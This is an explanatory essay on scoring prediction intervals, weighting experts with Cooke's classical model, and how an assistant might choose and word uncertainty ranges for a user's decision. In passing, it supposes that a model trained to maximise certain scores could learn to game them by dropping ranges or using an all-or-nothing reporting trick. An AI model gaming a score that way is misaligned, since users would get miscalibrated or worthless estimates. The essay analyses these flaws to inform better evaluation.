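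Counting hits makes sense when the interval's width is fixed in advance. For example, a courier who must promise a two-hour delivery window wants the window most likely to contain the arrival time. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that a hit-or-miss score is essentially the only one that rewards choosing that window.

Other rules measure coverage and average width over a whole set of questions and combine the two. Cooke's scores for experts, which the next section describes, also assess calibration over a set, but they combine it with concentration differently. One composite that engineers have used for wind power and electricity demand is the coverage width-based criterion, or CWC. It equals the average width if coverage reaches the stated level. If coverage falls short, it equals

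average width × (1 + e^(η × shortfall))

where η is a positive constant that the user picks. Lower is better. The formula has an obvious loophole, because a forecaster who gives only single points has an average width of zero and gets a perfect score of zero, even with no coverage at all. The criterion also jumps. With 1,000 questions and a 90% target, a forecaster whose hits drop from 900 to 899 sees the score at least double.

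*Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"* (Pinson and Tastu, 2014) showed that forecasters can game the CWC even when they reach the target coverage. In its example, the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and tends to fall near one of the ends. The ideal 90% range is 0.017 to 0.983, which gets a CWC of 0.966. A forecaster using the all-or-nothing trick described earlier reports "0 to 1" nine times in ten and the single value 0.5 the tenth time. This also reaches 90% coverage but gets a better (lower) CWC of 0.9. The interval score ranks the two correctly, at about 0.98 for the ideal range and 1.65 for the trick, because the outcome is usually far from 0.5 when the forecaster reports that value.

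A composite score of coverage and average width also rewards an assistant for sacrificing hard questions. Suppose an assistant answers 19 easy questions, on which its belief has a standard deviation of 10, and one hard question with a standard deviation of 1,000. Honest 90% ranges would have an average width of 196. If the assistant instead gave a single point for the hard question and 94.7% ranges for the easy ones, expected coverage would still be 90%, but the average width would fall to 37. The user with the hard question would get a worthless answer. The interval score avoids this problem because it scores each question separately and then averages the scores. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026), which considers both measures for judging time-series ranges, calls the interval score "a closer fit".

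### Equal tails or the shortest range?

The interval score rewards an equal-tailed range, which has the same chance of a miss on each side. For a skewed belief, a shorter range can have the same chance of being right. The equal-tailed 90% range for the newsletter is 193 to 5,180. The shortest 90% range is 37 to 3,613, which is 28% narrower, and nearly all of its 10% chance of a miss lies above the upper bound. The assistant could honestly label the shorter range 90%, but that range's expected interval score would be 9,181, worse than the equal-tailed range's 8,423.

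Brehmer and Gneiting show that, for many practically relevant sets of beliefs, no scoring rule makes the shortest range with a given probability the best one to report. One of their examples uses 90% ranges. Belief A spreads 90% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1, and belief B spreads 90% evenly between 0 and 2. Both spread the other 10% between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% range is "0 to 1" under A and "0 to 2" under B. If a tiny amount of B is mixed into A, the chance of an outcome between 0 and 1 drops just below 90%, so the shortest range jumps to "0 to 2". Expected scores change only gradually as B is mixed in, so a rule that scores "0 to 1" strictly better under A would still do so under a mixture close enough to A, where the shortest range is "0 to 2".

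The proof relies on beliefs with gaps, or stretches of values with no probability. Whether a suitable rule exists for smoother families, such as mixtures of normal distributions, is an open problem. Until someone finds one, a forecaster whose pay depends on a score has no clear incentive to report its shortest range truthfully.

Equal-tailed ranges also do not depend on the scale. The 5th percentile of the subscriber count is still the 5th percentile on a logarithmic scale. The shortest range does depend on the scale. On the logarithmic scale, the newsletter belief is symmetric and its shortest 90% range is 193 to 5,180. An assistant that reported shortest ranges would therefore have to say which scale it used. Equal tails are probably better for a reader who wants to know the least and the most to expect, although the shortest range suits someone who has to pay to prepare for each value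 in the range.

When the answer is a small whole number, ranges of different widths can have the same expected interval score. Suppose the possible counts are 0, 1, 2 and 3, with chances of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. At a stated level of 80%, the ranges "1 to 2", "0 to 2", "1 to 3" and "0 to 3" all have an expected score of exactly 3, although their chances of containing the count run from 80% to 100%. The forecaster therefore has no scoring incentive to pick the shortest range, so a forecaster whose coverage on small counts is above the stated level may not be too cautious.

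### Questions of very different sizes

An assistant might estimate a city's population, a newsletter's subscriber count and an inflation rate. If someone averages the interval scores, the population question will determine the average, because its errors are in the tens of thousands. Units also affect the average, since restating a distance in meters instead of kilometers multiplies its score by 1,000.

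Taking logarithms of the bounds and the outcome before scoring solves both problems. The width becomes ln(u/l), and the distance of a miss above the range becomes ln(outcome/u), so the score depends only on ratios. Qin and Andriushchenko use this version to compare language models. The score remains proper because taking logarithms preserves quantiles. For the newsletter, 193 to 5,180 is still the best 90% range, with an expected score of 4.13 on the log scale, compared with 7.17 for 500 to 2,000.

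Taking logs also changes how much misses on each side of the range matter. On the original scale, about 98% of the honest range's expected penalty for misses comes from outcomes above 5,180, because the lower bound is only 193 and a count can't be negative. An assistant could therefore set its lower bounds carelessly with little effect on its score. On the log scale, misses above and below the range contribute equally to the expected penalty.

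Epidemiologists disagree about whether large quantities should dominate scores. Bracher and colleagues argue that they should, since forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse error than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, reply that scoring absolute errors gives little weight to other important skills, such as predicting a new wave while case numbers are still low. They examined forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. For two-week forecasts of cases, the relationship they fitted implies that a forecast of 100,000 cases would typically have a weighted interval score about 3,200 times that of a forecast of 10. After taking logs, the ratio was about 2. The Hub's combined forecast ranked first on both scales, but the order of other models changed.

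Bracher's argument depends on adding up deaths, which are comparable across places. An assistant's errors in dollars, people and kilometers have no common unit, so a log scale seems the better default for averaging over unrelated questions. For one user making one decision, the original scale may better reflect how much an error matters.

The logarithm must be applied to the forecasts and outcomes before scoring. Taking the log of the finished score is improper, and in a simulation by Bosse's team, overconfident models did best under that rule. In the newsletter example, the expected log of the interval score is about 8.6 for the honest range and 8.3 for 500 to 2,000. Lower scores are better, so the overly narrow range wins, because the logarithm shrinks the large penalties for misses that had made it score worse.

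Bosse and colleagues warn that dividing each score by the true value, another way to put questions on one scale, can also make a rule improper. It reduces the penalty when the outcome is large, so forecasters get the best expected score by treating large outcomes as less likely than they believe. For the newsletter, the best-scoring "90%" range would become 71 to 1,906, which has only a 74% chance of containing the count.

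Zero and negative values have no logarithm. The usual remedy is to add a small constant, often 1, to every bound and outcome, but the size of the constant affects the results. In the European data, a constant of 0.001 gave the smallest countries the most weight. Ranges that start at zero also become very wide on the log scale. After adding 1, "0 to 100" is as wide as "100 to 10,200".

The log score doesn't require choosing a scale. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) proves that the difference between two forecasts' log scores stays the same under any smooth transformation, such as converting wind speed to wind power. The paper also gives an example in which one forecast has the better CRPS before a cubic transformation and the other has the better CRPS after it.

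### Rules built for practice

People learning to set ranges often find proper scores confusing. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes the design of an app in which users answer thousands of questions and see points after each one. Users expected to gain points when their range contained the answer, but the interval score deducts points for width even then. They expected about zero points when they admitted ignorance by giving an enormous range, but the interval score penalizes such ranges heavily. One terrible answer could also wipe out all their earlier progress.

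Greenberg therefore gave up propriety and designed two rules, "Distance" for quantities such as dates and "Order of magnitude" for quantities that could be wrong by large factors. If the outcome lies inside the range, the user earns

10 × (4rt/s²) × 1/(1 + s)

where r and t are the distances from the outcome to the two bounds and s is the width, all divided by a constant that sets the scale. The middle factor is 1 at the center of the range and 0 at either edge, and the last factor rewards narrowness. A miss costs points roughly as it does under the interval score, but no answer can lose more than about 57. The second rule measures distances and widths in logarithms. Before scoring, it also lowers the lower bound by 40% and raises the upper bound by 40%, so that an answer right at the edge earns something.

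These changes distort the incentives more for some questions than for others. For the newsletter, the highest-scoring 90% range under the "Order of magnitude" rule is about 185 to 6,450. It has a 92% chance of containing the count, so a user who gives an honest 90% range loses few points. But if the user knows a quantity to within about 10%, with a log standard deviation of 0.1, the honest 90% range earns 7.6 points on average, while a single number slightly above the median earns 8.0, because the automatic widening provides more room than the user needs. People practicing with an app may never notice, but a model trained to maximize the same points could learn to stop giving ranges for the quantities it knows best.

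## How does expert elicitation combine statistical accuracy with information?

The interval score and similar scores judge each answer separately and average the results, but analysts who need estimates from human experts often judge a set of answers together. Their best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it to estimate the burden of food-borne disease, the danger from a volcano on Montserrat and the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea-level rise. Nobody can check such estimates in time to act on them, so the analyst first tests the experts on questions with known answers.

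### From percentiles to a p-value

The test consists of seed questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200.

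For each question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers if the expert is calibrated. The analyst counts how many true answers fell in each bin and calculates

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

Here N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the observed share in bin k and pₖ is the expected share. The sum is the relative entropy between the two sets of shares, which is zero when they match and grows as they diverge. If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, T roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value, the probability that a calibrated expert would get a T at least this large. The table shows some possible results for 20 seed questions.

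| True answers in each bin | Coverage of the 90% ranges | T | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 90% | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 80% | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 60% | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 100% | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| 1, 2, 16, 1 | 90% | 12.4 | 0.006 |

With 20 questions, ranges that are too narrow can lower an expert's statistical accuracy much more than ranges that are too wide. A calibrated expert would miss about twice. An expert with enormous ranges can avoid only those two misses, so their statistical accuracy stays at 0.24 as long as the answers split evenly around their medians. An overprecise expert can miss many more times than expected. If their ranges contain 60% of the answers, their statistical accuracy drops below 0.05 after 13 questions, while an expert who never misses would need 38 questions to drop that low. However, two misses too few lower the score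 more than two too many (to 0.24 rather than 0.62), so the test isn't inherently lenient towards wide ranges.

The expert in the last row usually guesses too low, since 17 of the 20 answers lie above the expert's median estimates. Coverage would not reveal this fault, because the expert's ranges contain exactly 90% of the answers.

Luck strongly affects these scores. A calibrated expert's statistical accuracy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so scoring 0.8 rather than 0.3 is little evidence of better calibration. In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2022) says that 10 seed questions, the usual number, can identify only large differences between experts.

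### Information and the weight

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's answers are, and it doesn't depend on the true answers except through the range used for comparison. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. The expert's information on that question is

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

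where rₖ is the share of the agreed range that lies in bin k. The analyst measures these shares on a logarithmic scale if the experts think in orders of magnitude.

Suppose the agreed range for the newsletter is 10 to 100,000 subscribers, on a log scale. An adviser whose three percentiles are 193, 1,000 and 5,180 gets an information score of 0.65, and one whose percentiles are 500, 1,000 and 2,000 gets 1.40. Halving the distance between the outer percentiles on the log scale adds roughly 0.6 to the score.

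An expert's weight is their statistical accuracy multiplied by their average information, or zero if their statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. Suppose each adviser's information score doesn't vary across the 20 seed questions. The bins contain 0, 10, 10 and 0 answers for the adviser with wider ranges, and 4, 6, 6 and 4 for the adviser with narrower ones. The products are 0.15 and 0.008, so the first adviser gets 95% of the weight, or all of it if the cut-off is 0.05. Without a cut-off, the second adviser's ranges would have to be about a trillion times narrower, and still contain as many answers, to earn equal weight.

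Cooke's method multiplies statistical accuracy by information, and he designed the product so that statistical accuracy dominates. He calls information a "slow" function and statistical accuracy a fast one, because information typically varies by a factor of less than 3 within a panel, while statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017) analysed in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically about 890,000 times the worst's. The method therefore comes close to maximising sharpness subject to calibration. But luck can outweigh real differences in knowledge, because a calibrated expert who happens to score 0.8 on statistical accuracy beats an equally calibrated one who happens to score 0.3 and has twice the information.

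The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights. Averaging the percentiles would be simpler but can produce a range that no expert believes. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the bounds gives 5 to 6. For the ground beef question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the averaged distributions were close to the true answer of 200. Anyone who combines several replies from a language model must also choose between averaging distributions and averaging percentiles.

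### What the weight rewards

Cooke's weight is a proper score only in the long run and only for average probabilities. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges but believes that 15% of the answers will fall outside them. As the number of seed questions grows, T will grow in proportion, statistical accuracy will fall below any cut-off, and the expert will lose all weight however informative the ranges are. To keep any weight in the long run, an expert must give percentiles whose bins the expert expects to contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers on average. Cooke's proof assumes that the expert considers the questions independent.

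*Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), by the decision analyst Robert Clemen, examines whether the weights encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly for each separate quantity. They don't, because the all-or-nothing trick from earlier sections also works here. Suppose an expert is as uncertain about each of 20 quantities as in the newsletter example, and the agreed range is always 10 to 100,000. For 18 of the quantities, the expert gives 99.5% ranges but labels them 90%. For the other two, the expert gives three almost identical percentiles, at the very bottom of the agreed range for one and at the very top for the other.

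The bins will then contain close to 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers, for an average statistical accuracy of about 0.8, compared with roughly 0.5 for honest reports. Average information can also rise, because a range one millionth as wide as the agreed range has an information score of about 12, and two of these raise the average from 0.65 to about 1.4. Experts interviewed by an analyst are unlikely to try this, but a model trained to maximise the weight might learn to do it.

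Cooke rejects scoring each answer separately and adding up the scores. In his simplest example, a forecaster gives heads a probability of one half on each of 100 coin tosses. Heads and tails earn the same score, so the total is the same for 100 heads as for 50 heads and 50 tails, even though 100 heads would show that the forecaster was wrong about the coin.

In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke compares two forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days. Both use each of ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, on 100 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, every day with a forecast above 50% is rainy and every other day is dry. Cooke. scores both with the quadratic score, a standard proper score for yes-or-no events in which higher is better. The second forecaster is badly miscalibrated but scores 0.835, against 0.665 for the first.

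For many decisions, the second forecaster is more useful, despite Cooke's later warning, "Woe unto anyone basing his decisions on expert 2's forecasts." Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds a fixed threshold between 5% and 95% would carry it equally often with either forecaster but get wet less often with the second. Miscalibration does harm people who use the probabilities themselves. For example, an insurer that priced rain cover at the second forecaster's 65% would pay out every time. Cooke's example therefore shows that proper scores reward knowledge that calibration does not measure, as well as the reverse.

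Testing a set of answers together also relies on the assumption that the seed questions are independent, and often they aren't. If all 20 concern newsletters launched in the same year, one change to a social media platform could push every count below expectations. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) simulated calibrated experts answering questions with a common cause. Under the strongest dependence tested, 25% of the experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05 with 20 questions, and 68% did with 100.

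In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The simplest correction is to use the smaller number as N. If the 20 questions in the table were equivalent to 12 independent ones, the expert with counts of 4, 6, 6, 4 would have a statistical accuracy of 0.06 instead of 0.006.

### Does weighting beat a simple average?

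On the seed questions, which are used to set the weights, Cooke's method nearly always beats giving every expert the same weight. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's method had the higher product of statistical accuracy and information in 44 of the first 45 studies. Clemen tested whether the advantage would carry over to new questions by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights from the rest and using them to predict the missing answer. The weighted average did better than equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

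In his reply, Cooke objected that removing one question at a time favours the wrong experts. Colson and Cooke give the example of two experts who put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%. If the experts are weighted by how well they predicted the tosses, they get equal weight after equal numbers of heads and tails, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who expected heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The test then uses that forecast to predict the removed tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the forecast is always biased against the removed result.

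Cooke instead took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each, split the questions in half, and used each half to predict the other. The weighted average won 20 of 26 comparisons. The chance of at least 20 wins would be about 0.005 if neither method were better and the comparisons were independent, but the two comparisons from each study involved the same experts.

Colson and Cooke then tested 33 newer studies. For each study, they set the weights using each possible selection of about 80% of the seed questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. The weighted average scored better than the equal-weight average in 26 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and the weighted average scored better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least that lopsided in its favor would be less than one in five million.

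These results show that weighting produces more informative forecasts on new questions, but not better-calibrated ones. In the 49 studies, average statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was 0.43 for the weighted average and 0.54 for the equal one. The weighted average won because its distributions were narrower, so its 42 wins are good evidence only for someone who accepts Cooke's tradeoff between accuracy and width. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning* argues that judging the method by its own product of scores may favour it. The held-out sets are also small. A study with 10 seed questions leaves two for testing, which can reveal little about calibration.

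There is stronger evidence that experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members, 1,000 times per study, to see how much the experts' scores would vary by chance. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Chance alone would produce about two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that chance could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

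Equal weighting is still a reasonable fallback. About three quarters of the 530 experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, but the equally weighted average scored above 0.05 in 55 of the 58 studies Cooke lists. Averaging distributions widens the result where experts disagree, which offsets much of their individual overprecision. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse.

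Even for a single best guess, most of the gain comes from averaging the experts' distributions instead of their medians, and weighting the experts adds a smaller improvement. On the seed questions, the average of the experts' medians was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the median of the weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as far as the median of the equally weighted one.

### Seed questions for a language model

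As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published Cooke's two scores for percentiles given by language models. The closest attempt is Zheng and Zhang's *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026). They asked seven models for probabilities on multiple-choice questions and weighted each model in each subject by its average log score on seed questions. They borrow Cooke's seed questions but score each answer separately, which he advises against.

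On MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, the weighted combination was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 83.8% for equal weights. The best single model scored 88.0%, so the main benefit of weighting was to limit the influence of the weaker models.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, came closer to Cooke's format by rerunning a 2019 study of ice sheets with panels of five simulated experts, based on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, and asking for the same three percentiles. But they weighted the answers equally rather than by performance on seed questions. Both panels' median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. Without a common set of seed questions, it is hard to say which panel deserves more trust. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against known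 answers a key unresolved challenge for simulated experts.

Seed questions for an assistant should resemble the questions it will face. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) describes a study that tested experts on past changes in food prices before asking about future ones. But a language model may have seen past prices in training, and would then be given weight for its memory rather than its judgement. Its seed questions should therefore have answers that are unpublished or newer than its training data, and that it can't search for. For the newsletter, the analyst could use private first-year subscriber counts from newsletters launched in different years and markets, so that a single cause is less likely to have affected them all.

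Each subject also needs enough questions of its own. Zheng and Zhang's subject-specific weights were less accurate than a single weight per model with five seed questions per subject (85.9% against 86.5%), but more accurate with fifty (87.4% against 86.8%). Cooke's test needs about 100 independent questions to meet the usual rule of thumb of five expected answers in every bin, because each outer bin should receive only 5% of the answers.

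A model can answer thousands of questions, but a p-value is a poor measure of quality when N is that large. Suppose a model's 90% ranges contain 87% of the answers, with equal misses on each side. Its statistical accuracy would be about 0.03 on 1,000 questions and effectively zero on 10,000, although its ranges would be equally good. When experts have answered different numbers of questions, Cooke uses the smallest number in the formula for all of them and leaves the observed shares unchanged. An analyst could similarly set N to 20 for a model that had answered 10,000 questions, which would raise its statistical accuracy to 0.98. The choice of N would then determine how much weight miscalibration gets relative to width, much as α does in the interval score.

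## How wide a range should an assistant give for a particular question?

A proper score rewards an honest report at any stated level, so it doesn't determine whether the newsletter's owner should get a 50% range or a 95% one. Forecasters usually pick the level by habit. The economist Clive Granger observed in 1996 that academic writers focused almost exclusively on 95% ranges, which he found embarrassingly wide, while practical forecasters seemed to prefer 50%. For the newsletter, the 95% range is 141 to 7,099 subscribers, and the 50% range is 509 to 1,963.

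Landon and Singpurwalla (2007), in *Choosing a Coverage Probability for Prediction Intervals*, cite Granger and argue that the coverage probability should depend on how much wide ranges and misses harm the person using the range. They build on Winkler (1972), who treated the range as a decision.

One example is a university that wants to know how many first-year students will return for a second year. A wider range means the university must hold more money in reserve, but if the count falls outside the range, it has budgeted badly. The estimate is a normal distribution with a mean of 2,140 and a standard deviation of about 20. A range of width d carries a penalty of √d. A count outside the range adds a further penalty, which is the squared distance from the range divided by 40 if the count is above it and by 10 if below. Among ranges centered on the mean, the expected total penalty is lowest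 for the 88% range, 2,109 to 2,171, which has a width of 62. A 95% range would raise the expected penalty by only about 3%, but a 50% range would raise it by 42%.

Landon and Singpurwalla chose these cost functions for illustration and considered only ranges centered on the mean. Because of that restriction, swapping the two penalties would still give 88%, even though the penalty for a count below the range is four times the penalty for one equally far above it. If the university could move each bound separately, its best range would be about 2,105 to 2,162, which extends further below the mean than above it and has an 83% chance of containing the count.

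The calculation is simpler when the penalty for a miss is proportional to its distance from the range, as in the interval score. If each subscriber beyond the upper bound is penalized *a* times as much as each subscriber of width, the best upper bound leaves a 1/*a* chance that the true count is higher. The same rule applies to the lower bound, with its own multiple. With multiples of 10 above and 5 below, the newsletter's best range runs from the 20th percentile to the 90th, or 431 to 3,602 subscribers, and its stated level is 70%.

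The penalty for a miss should grow with the distance between the range and the true value. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, showed that adding a range's width to its chance of a miss can lead to paradoxical ranges. The flat penalty in the section on scoring rules had this kind of fault, because the best answer under it was a single point when uncertainty was greatest.

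### When the asker needs one number

Many people who ask for an estimate will act on a single figure. Suppose the owner wants to send every new subscriber a printed booklet and must order the booklets before the launch. Each unused booklet wastes $1, and each missing one costs $9 in rush printing. The owner's cost is therefore ten times the pinball loss for the 90th percentile, so the best order is that percentile, 3,602. In general, the best stock is the quantile at the level

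cost of shortage ÷ (cost of shortage + cost of surplus)

For this owner, the expected costs of several possible orders are:

| Booklets ordered | Position in the belief | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Median | $8,223 |
| 1,649 | Mean | $6,313 |
| 3,602 | 90th percentile | $4,767 |
| 5,180 | 95th percentile | $5,220 |

The same belief about the count can supply different figures for different uses. Two friends who want to bet at even odds on whether the count will be over or under a line need the median, 1,000. If they set the line at 3,602, "under" would win nine times in ten. An owner who promises a sponsor a minimum number of readers, and can accept a one-in-ten chance of falling short, needs the 10th percentile, 278.

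No fixed level serves all of these people. If the assistant always gave 50% ranges, the owner would see "509 to 1,963" and have to guess how far the upper tail extends. Someone who assumed a normal distribution would put the 90th percentile at 2,617, and ordering that many booklets would raise the expected cost by about $300. A 90% range contains all three figures but doesn't identify any of them. An 80% range suits this owner because its upper bound is the 90th percentile. If a missing booklet cost $19, however, the right order would be the upper bound of the 90% range.

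### What to put in the reply

An assistant can express its belief about the newsletter in several ways, which differ in how much the owner has to read and in what they leave out.

| Reply | Words | Numbers to take in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About 1,000, give or take a factor of three" | 9 | 2 | The stated level |
| "An 80% chance of between 280 and 3,600" | 8 | 3 | A best guess |
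| "About 1,000, with a 50% chance of 510 to 2,000 and a 90% chance of 190 to 5,200" | 18 | 7 | The chance of passing a particular count |
| "An 18% chance of more than 2,500" | 7 | 2 | Everything except one threshold |

The first reply suits casual conversation. A factor of three either way has a 73% chance of being right here, but the owner can't know that. Adding a median to the second reply takes only a few words and avoids the loss of trust that van der Bles and colleagues found when a range came without a best estimate.

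The last reply is best if the owner plans to move to a more expensive mailing service once the count passes 2,500. From the 90% range alone, the owner could conclude only that the chance of passing 2,500 is between 5% and 95%. Adding the median would narrow this to between 5% and 50%, and adding the 50% range would narrow it further, to between 5% and 25%. The direct answer, 18%, is shorter and more precise, but the assistant has to know the threshold to give it, and the answer would be much less useful if the owner's plans changed.

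Reporting several quantiles removes much of the conflict between informativeness and calibration. The owner can see from the narrow range where the count will probably fall and from the wide one what to be ready for, and both are honest because each is labeled. But the owner may read only the first figure or pass only that one on to a colleague, in which case it serves as the assistant's whole answer.

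Software can impose the same limit. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, requires models whose output goes to a program to return exactly what the developer requested, in the requested format, even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. If the format is one whole number, the assistant can't return a range. For a field named "booklets to order", it should work out the relevant costs and return a high quantile. For a field named "expected subscribers", it has to choose between the mean, 1,649, and the median, 1,000, because the developer might want either.

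### How to narrow a range honestly

Before choosing a confidence level, the assistant should check whether it can learn something that would narrow the range at every level, most obviously by looking up the answer. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI rejects the reply "6,109,644", from the 2022 census, as probably out of date, and approves a web search that leads to "approximately 6,972,807". The approved figure is 14% higher, far more than a few years of ordinary growth would explain, so the sources evidently disagree about the starting population. A search can narrow a range only as far as good sources agree, so "Between 6 and 7 million, depending on the source" would be a better reply than either seven-digit figure. It would also follow OpenAI's advice, in the same part of the Spec, to round uncertain numbers.

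Another method is to split the quantity into parts that the assistant knows better than the whole. Suppose the assistant estimates that the newsletter's website will get about 5,000 visitors and that about 20% of them will subscribe, which gives the same median of 1,000. The log standard deviation is 0.4 for the number of visitors and 0.5 for the share who subscribe. If the two errors are independent, the log variances add up to 0.41, so the log standard deviation of the product is 0.64. The 90% range shrinks from 193–5,180 to 349–2,867.

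Multiplying the two lower bounds together, and then the two upper bounds, would give a range of 228 to 4,395. This is too wide for a 90% label. It has a 98% chance of containing the count, because both parts are unlikely to be at their extremes together. Assuming independence can make the range too narrow, since a popular subject might both bring in more visitors and persuade more of them to subscribe. If the correlation between the two errors is 0.5, the range 349–2,867 has only an 82% chance of containing the count. Splitting the estimate can also make it less precise. If each part had a log standard deviation of 0.8, the product's would be 1.13, and the assistant would do better to rely on its direct estimate.

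The assistant can also make its answer conditional. Fixing the size of the owner's mailing list, as in the first section, halves the log standard deviation and gives a 90% range of 439 to 2,276 for a list of typical size. The assistant has to state the condition along with the range. Without the words "if your list is of typical size", the same range has only a 59% chance of containing the count, because the list may be much larger or smaller. The range is 185 to 957 for a list one standard deviation below typical on the log scale, and 1,045 to 5,411 for a list one standard deviation above. These two ranges don't overlap, so the assistant has good reason to ask the owner about the list.

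In the stocking example, the owner's best order has an expected cost of $4,767 when the size of the list is unknown. If the assistant learns the exact size and adjusts the order to it, the expected cost falls to about $1,933. Asking that question, which takes a few seconds to answer, therefore saves more than $2,800 on average. The answer would matter much less to someone who was only curious.

In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI told its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. They should first try to find the missing information from context or a search. If they still need to ask, they should give a preliminary answer along with the question where feasible. For the newsletter, the assistant should give the owner a range and ask about the mailing list in the same reply.

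### Calibration, the listener or the decision?

Someone who puts calibration first could have the assistant use one level, say 90%, for every question. Users would learn what its ranges mean, and anyone could check them by counting misses. The assistant also couldn't pick a flattering level for each answer. Landon and Singpurwalla concede that under their method the best level may change from one forecast to the next, which they call unattractive but necessary for coherence. If the level varies, people can still check the ranges as long as the assistant states the level each time. They can group the ranges by level, although each group will be smaller and its coverage less certain.

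People often find an estimate more useful when it is narrower than a 90% range. If the owner is only wondering aloud, "about 1,000" is a good reply, and a list of quantiles would be tiresome. But listeners' preferences are a poor guide when money depends on the answer. The owner might well prefer to hear "500 to 2,000", but an order of 2,000 booklets would run out almost a quarter of the time.

The argument for putting the decision first is that it gives a definite answer, while the other two approaches leave a choice. Critics of confidence intervals, a related kind of range for fixed but unknown quantities, have complained that different statistical methods give different intervals. Almudevar (2026) replies in *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem* that there is a single best choice once the interval's purpose is precisely defined.

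An assistant seldom knows the purpose that precisely. Landon and Singpurwalla suggest that people fall back on convention because costs are hard to determine. A wrong guess about the costs can also be expensive. If a missing booklet costs only $1, the same as a surplus one, ordering 3,602 has an expected cost of $2,516, compared with $1,126 for ordering the median.

Even when the assistant knows the costs, it should keep its recommendation separate from its forecast. An owner who asks how many people will subscribe and hears "3,602" may sell advertising on that basis. The assistant could instead say, "I'd order about 3,600 booklets, although the number of subscribers is as likely to be below 1,000 as above it," which helps the owner decide how many to order without distorting the estimate.

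An assistant should therefore choose a confidence level that suits the asker's decision whenever the asker has made that decision clear. Whatever level it chooses, its ranges should contain the true value as often as that level implies. When the purpose is unknown, a median with an 80% range is a reasonable default. It is brief, and one of its bounds is the right figure to act on when an error in one direction is nine times as bad as an equal error in the other.

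### What developers have written down

OpenAI's 2025 rules combined these approaches. As a rule of thumb, models were to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. This prioritized the user's decision, while the default wording prioritized the listener. Models were to use phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer explicitly asked for them. For uncertain quantities, OpenAI recommended "about", round numbers and sometimes a range. For example, if a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, "over 100" and "100-150" are acceptable, while "127" is a violation. The 100-150 range has no stated confidence level, so nobody could check its calibration.

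The 2025 Spec also ranked the possible outcomes. A confident right answer was best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order alone doesn't determine when to hedge. Suppose hedging loses 1 point when the answer is right and saves 9 points when it is wrong. A model that is right with probability p should hedge when

p × 1 < (1 − p) × 9

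that is, when it is less than 90% sure. If hedging saved only 1 point, the threshold would be 50%. A developer who wanted consistent behavior would have to specify the sizes of these gaps, just as someone has to choose α in the interval score. The ranking also assumes that an answer is either right or wrong, whereas a range can be right and still too wide to help.

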